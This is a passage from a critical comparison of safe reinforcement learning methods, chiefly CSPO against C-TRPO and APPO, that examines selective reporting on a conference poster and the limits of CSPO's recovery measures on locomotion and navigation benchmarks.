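Of the three methods, CSPO had the highest return within budget on every task except HalfCheetah, where C-TRPO had a 37% higher return at almost the same cost. The *CSPO* conference poster compares the method with the "best baseline" on six tasks and omits HalfCheetah. For Hopper, it gives that baseline's return as 1,559, although C-TRPO reached 1,597 within budget. The comparison also favours CSPO somewhat because f was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, whereas C-TRPO, for example, normally uses the same barrier strength for every task. A schedule that sets f automatically gave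 similar safety but no consistent gain in reward.

### Measuring recovery

Final costs do not show how a method recovers, so *CSPO* introduces three measures:

- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy is back within budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.
- Violation frequency is the share of epochs over budget, leaving out the first 30% of training.

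CSPO had a shorter average time to safety than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on all nine tasks, for example 3.1 epochs against 7.1 on Point Goal and 2.3 against 20.7 on Hopper. APPO is a closer comparison because it adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian but does not scale it by the cost gradient. CSPO recovered faster than APPO on six tasks, but APPO was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, taking 3.2 epochs on HalfCheetah against CSPO's 8.2. The scaling therefore helps on some tasks but not on others. Both methods kept reward preservation close to 1 on most tasks.

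On the three tasks where APPO was faster, CSPO also took longer to recover when the cost was steep than when it was flat. On Humanoid, it took 6.2 epochs compared with 2.3. *CSPO* describes this as intended caution, since large corrections can overshoot when the cost is steep.

A method can return to safety quickly and still violate the budget often. On Ant, CSPO was over budget in about 123 epochs, almost the same number as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. CSPO's final cost there was 24.5, so noise alone would often push a measurement above the budget of 25 and back again, and each such crossing counts as a quick recovery. Cost regret would separate these small excesses from serious ones, but *CSPO* doesn't report it.

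The recovery measures cover CSPO and five other primal-dual methods, but not C-TRPO, IPO or P3O. Violation frequency also leaves out the part of training in which a randomly initialised policy would first have to come within budget. The zero-budget runs cover that period, since every policy in them is over budget or exactly on it, and they are good evidence that pure cost reduction can leave a policy safe but useless. But they cannot show how quickly C-TRPO returns to a budget of 25, or whether its barrier keeps it there. Neither paper tested this by starting every method from the same over-budget policy and recording its cost regret.

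*SB-TRPO* places safe exploration outside its scope and assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. CSPO's correction begins only after a violation, so a good recovery score requires policies that violate the constraints, which safe exploration is meant to exclude.
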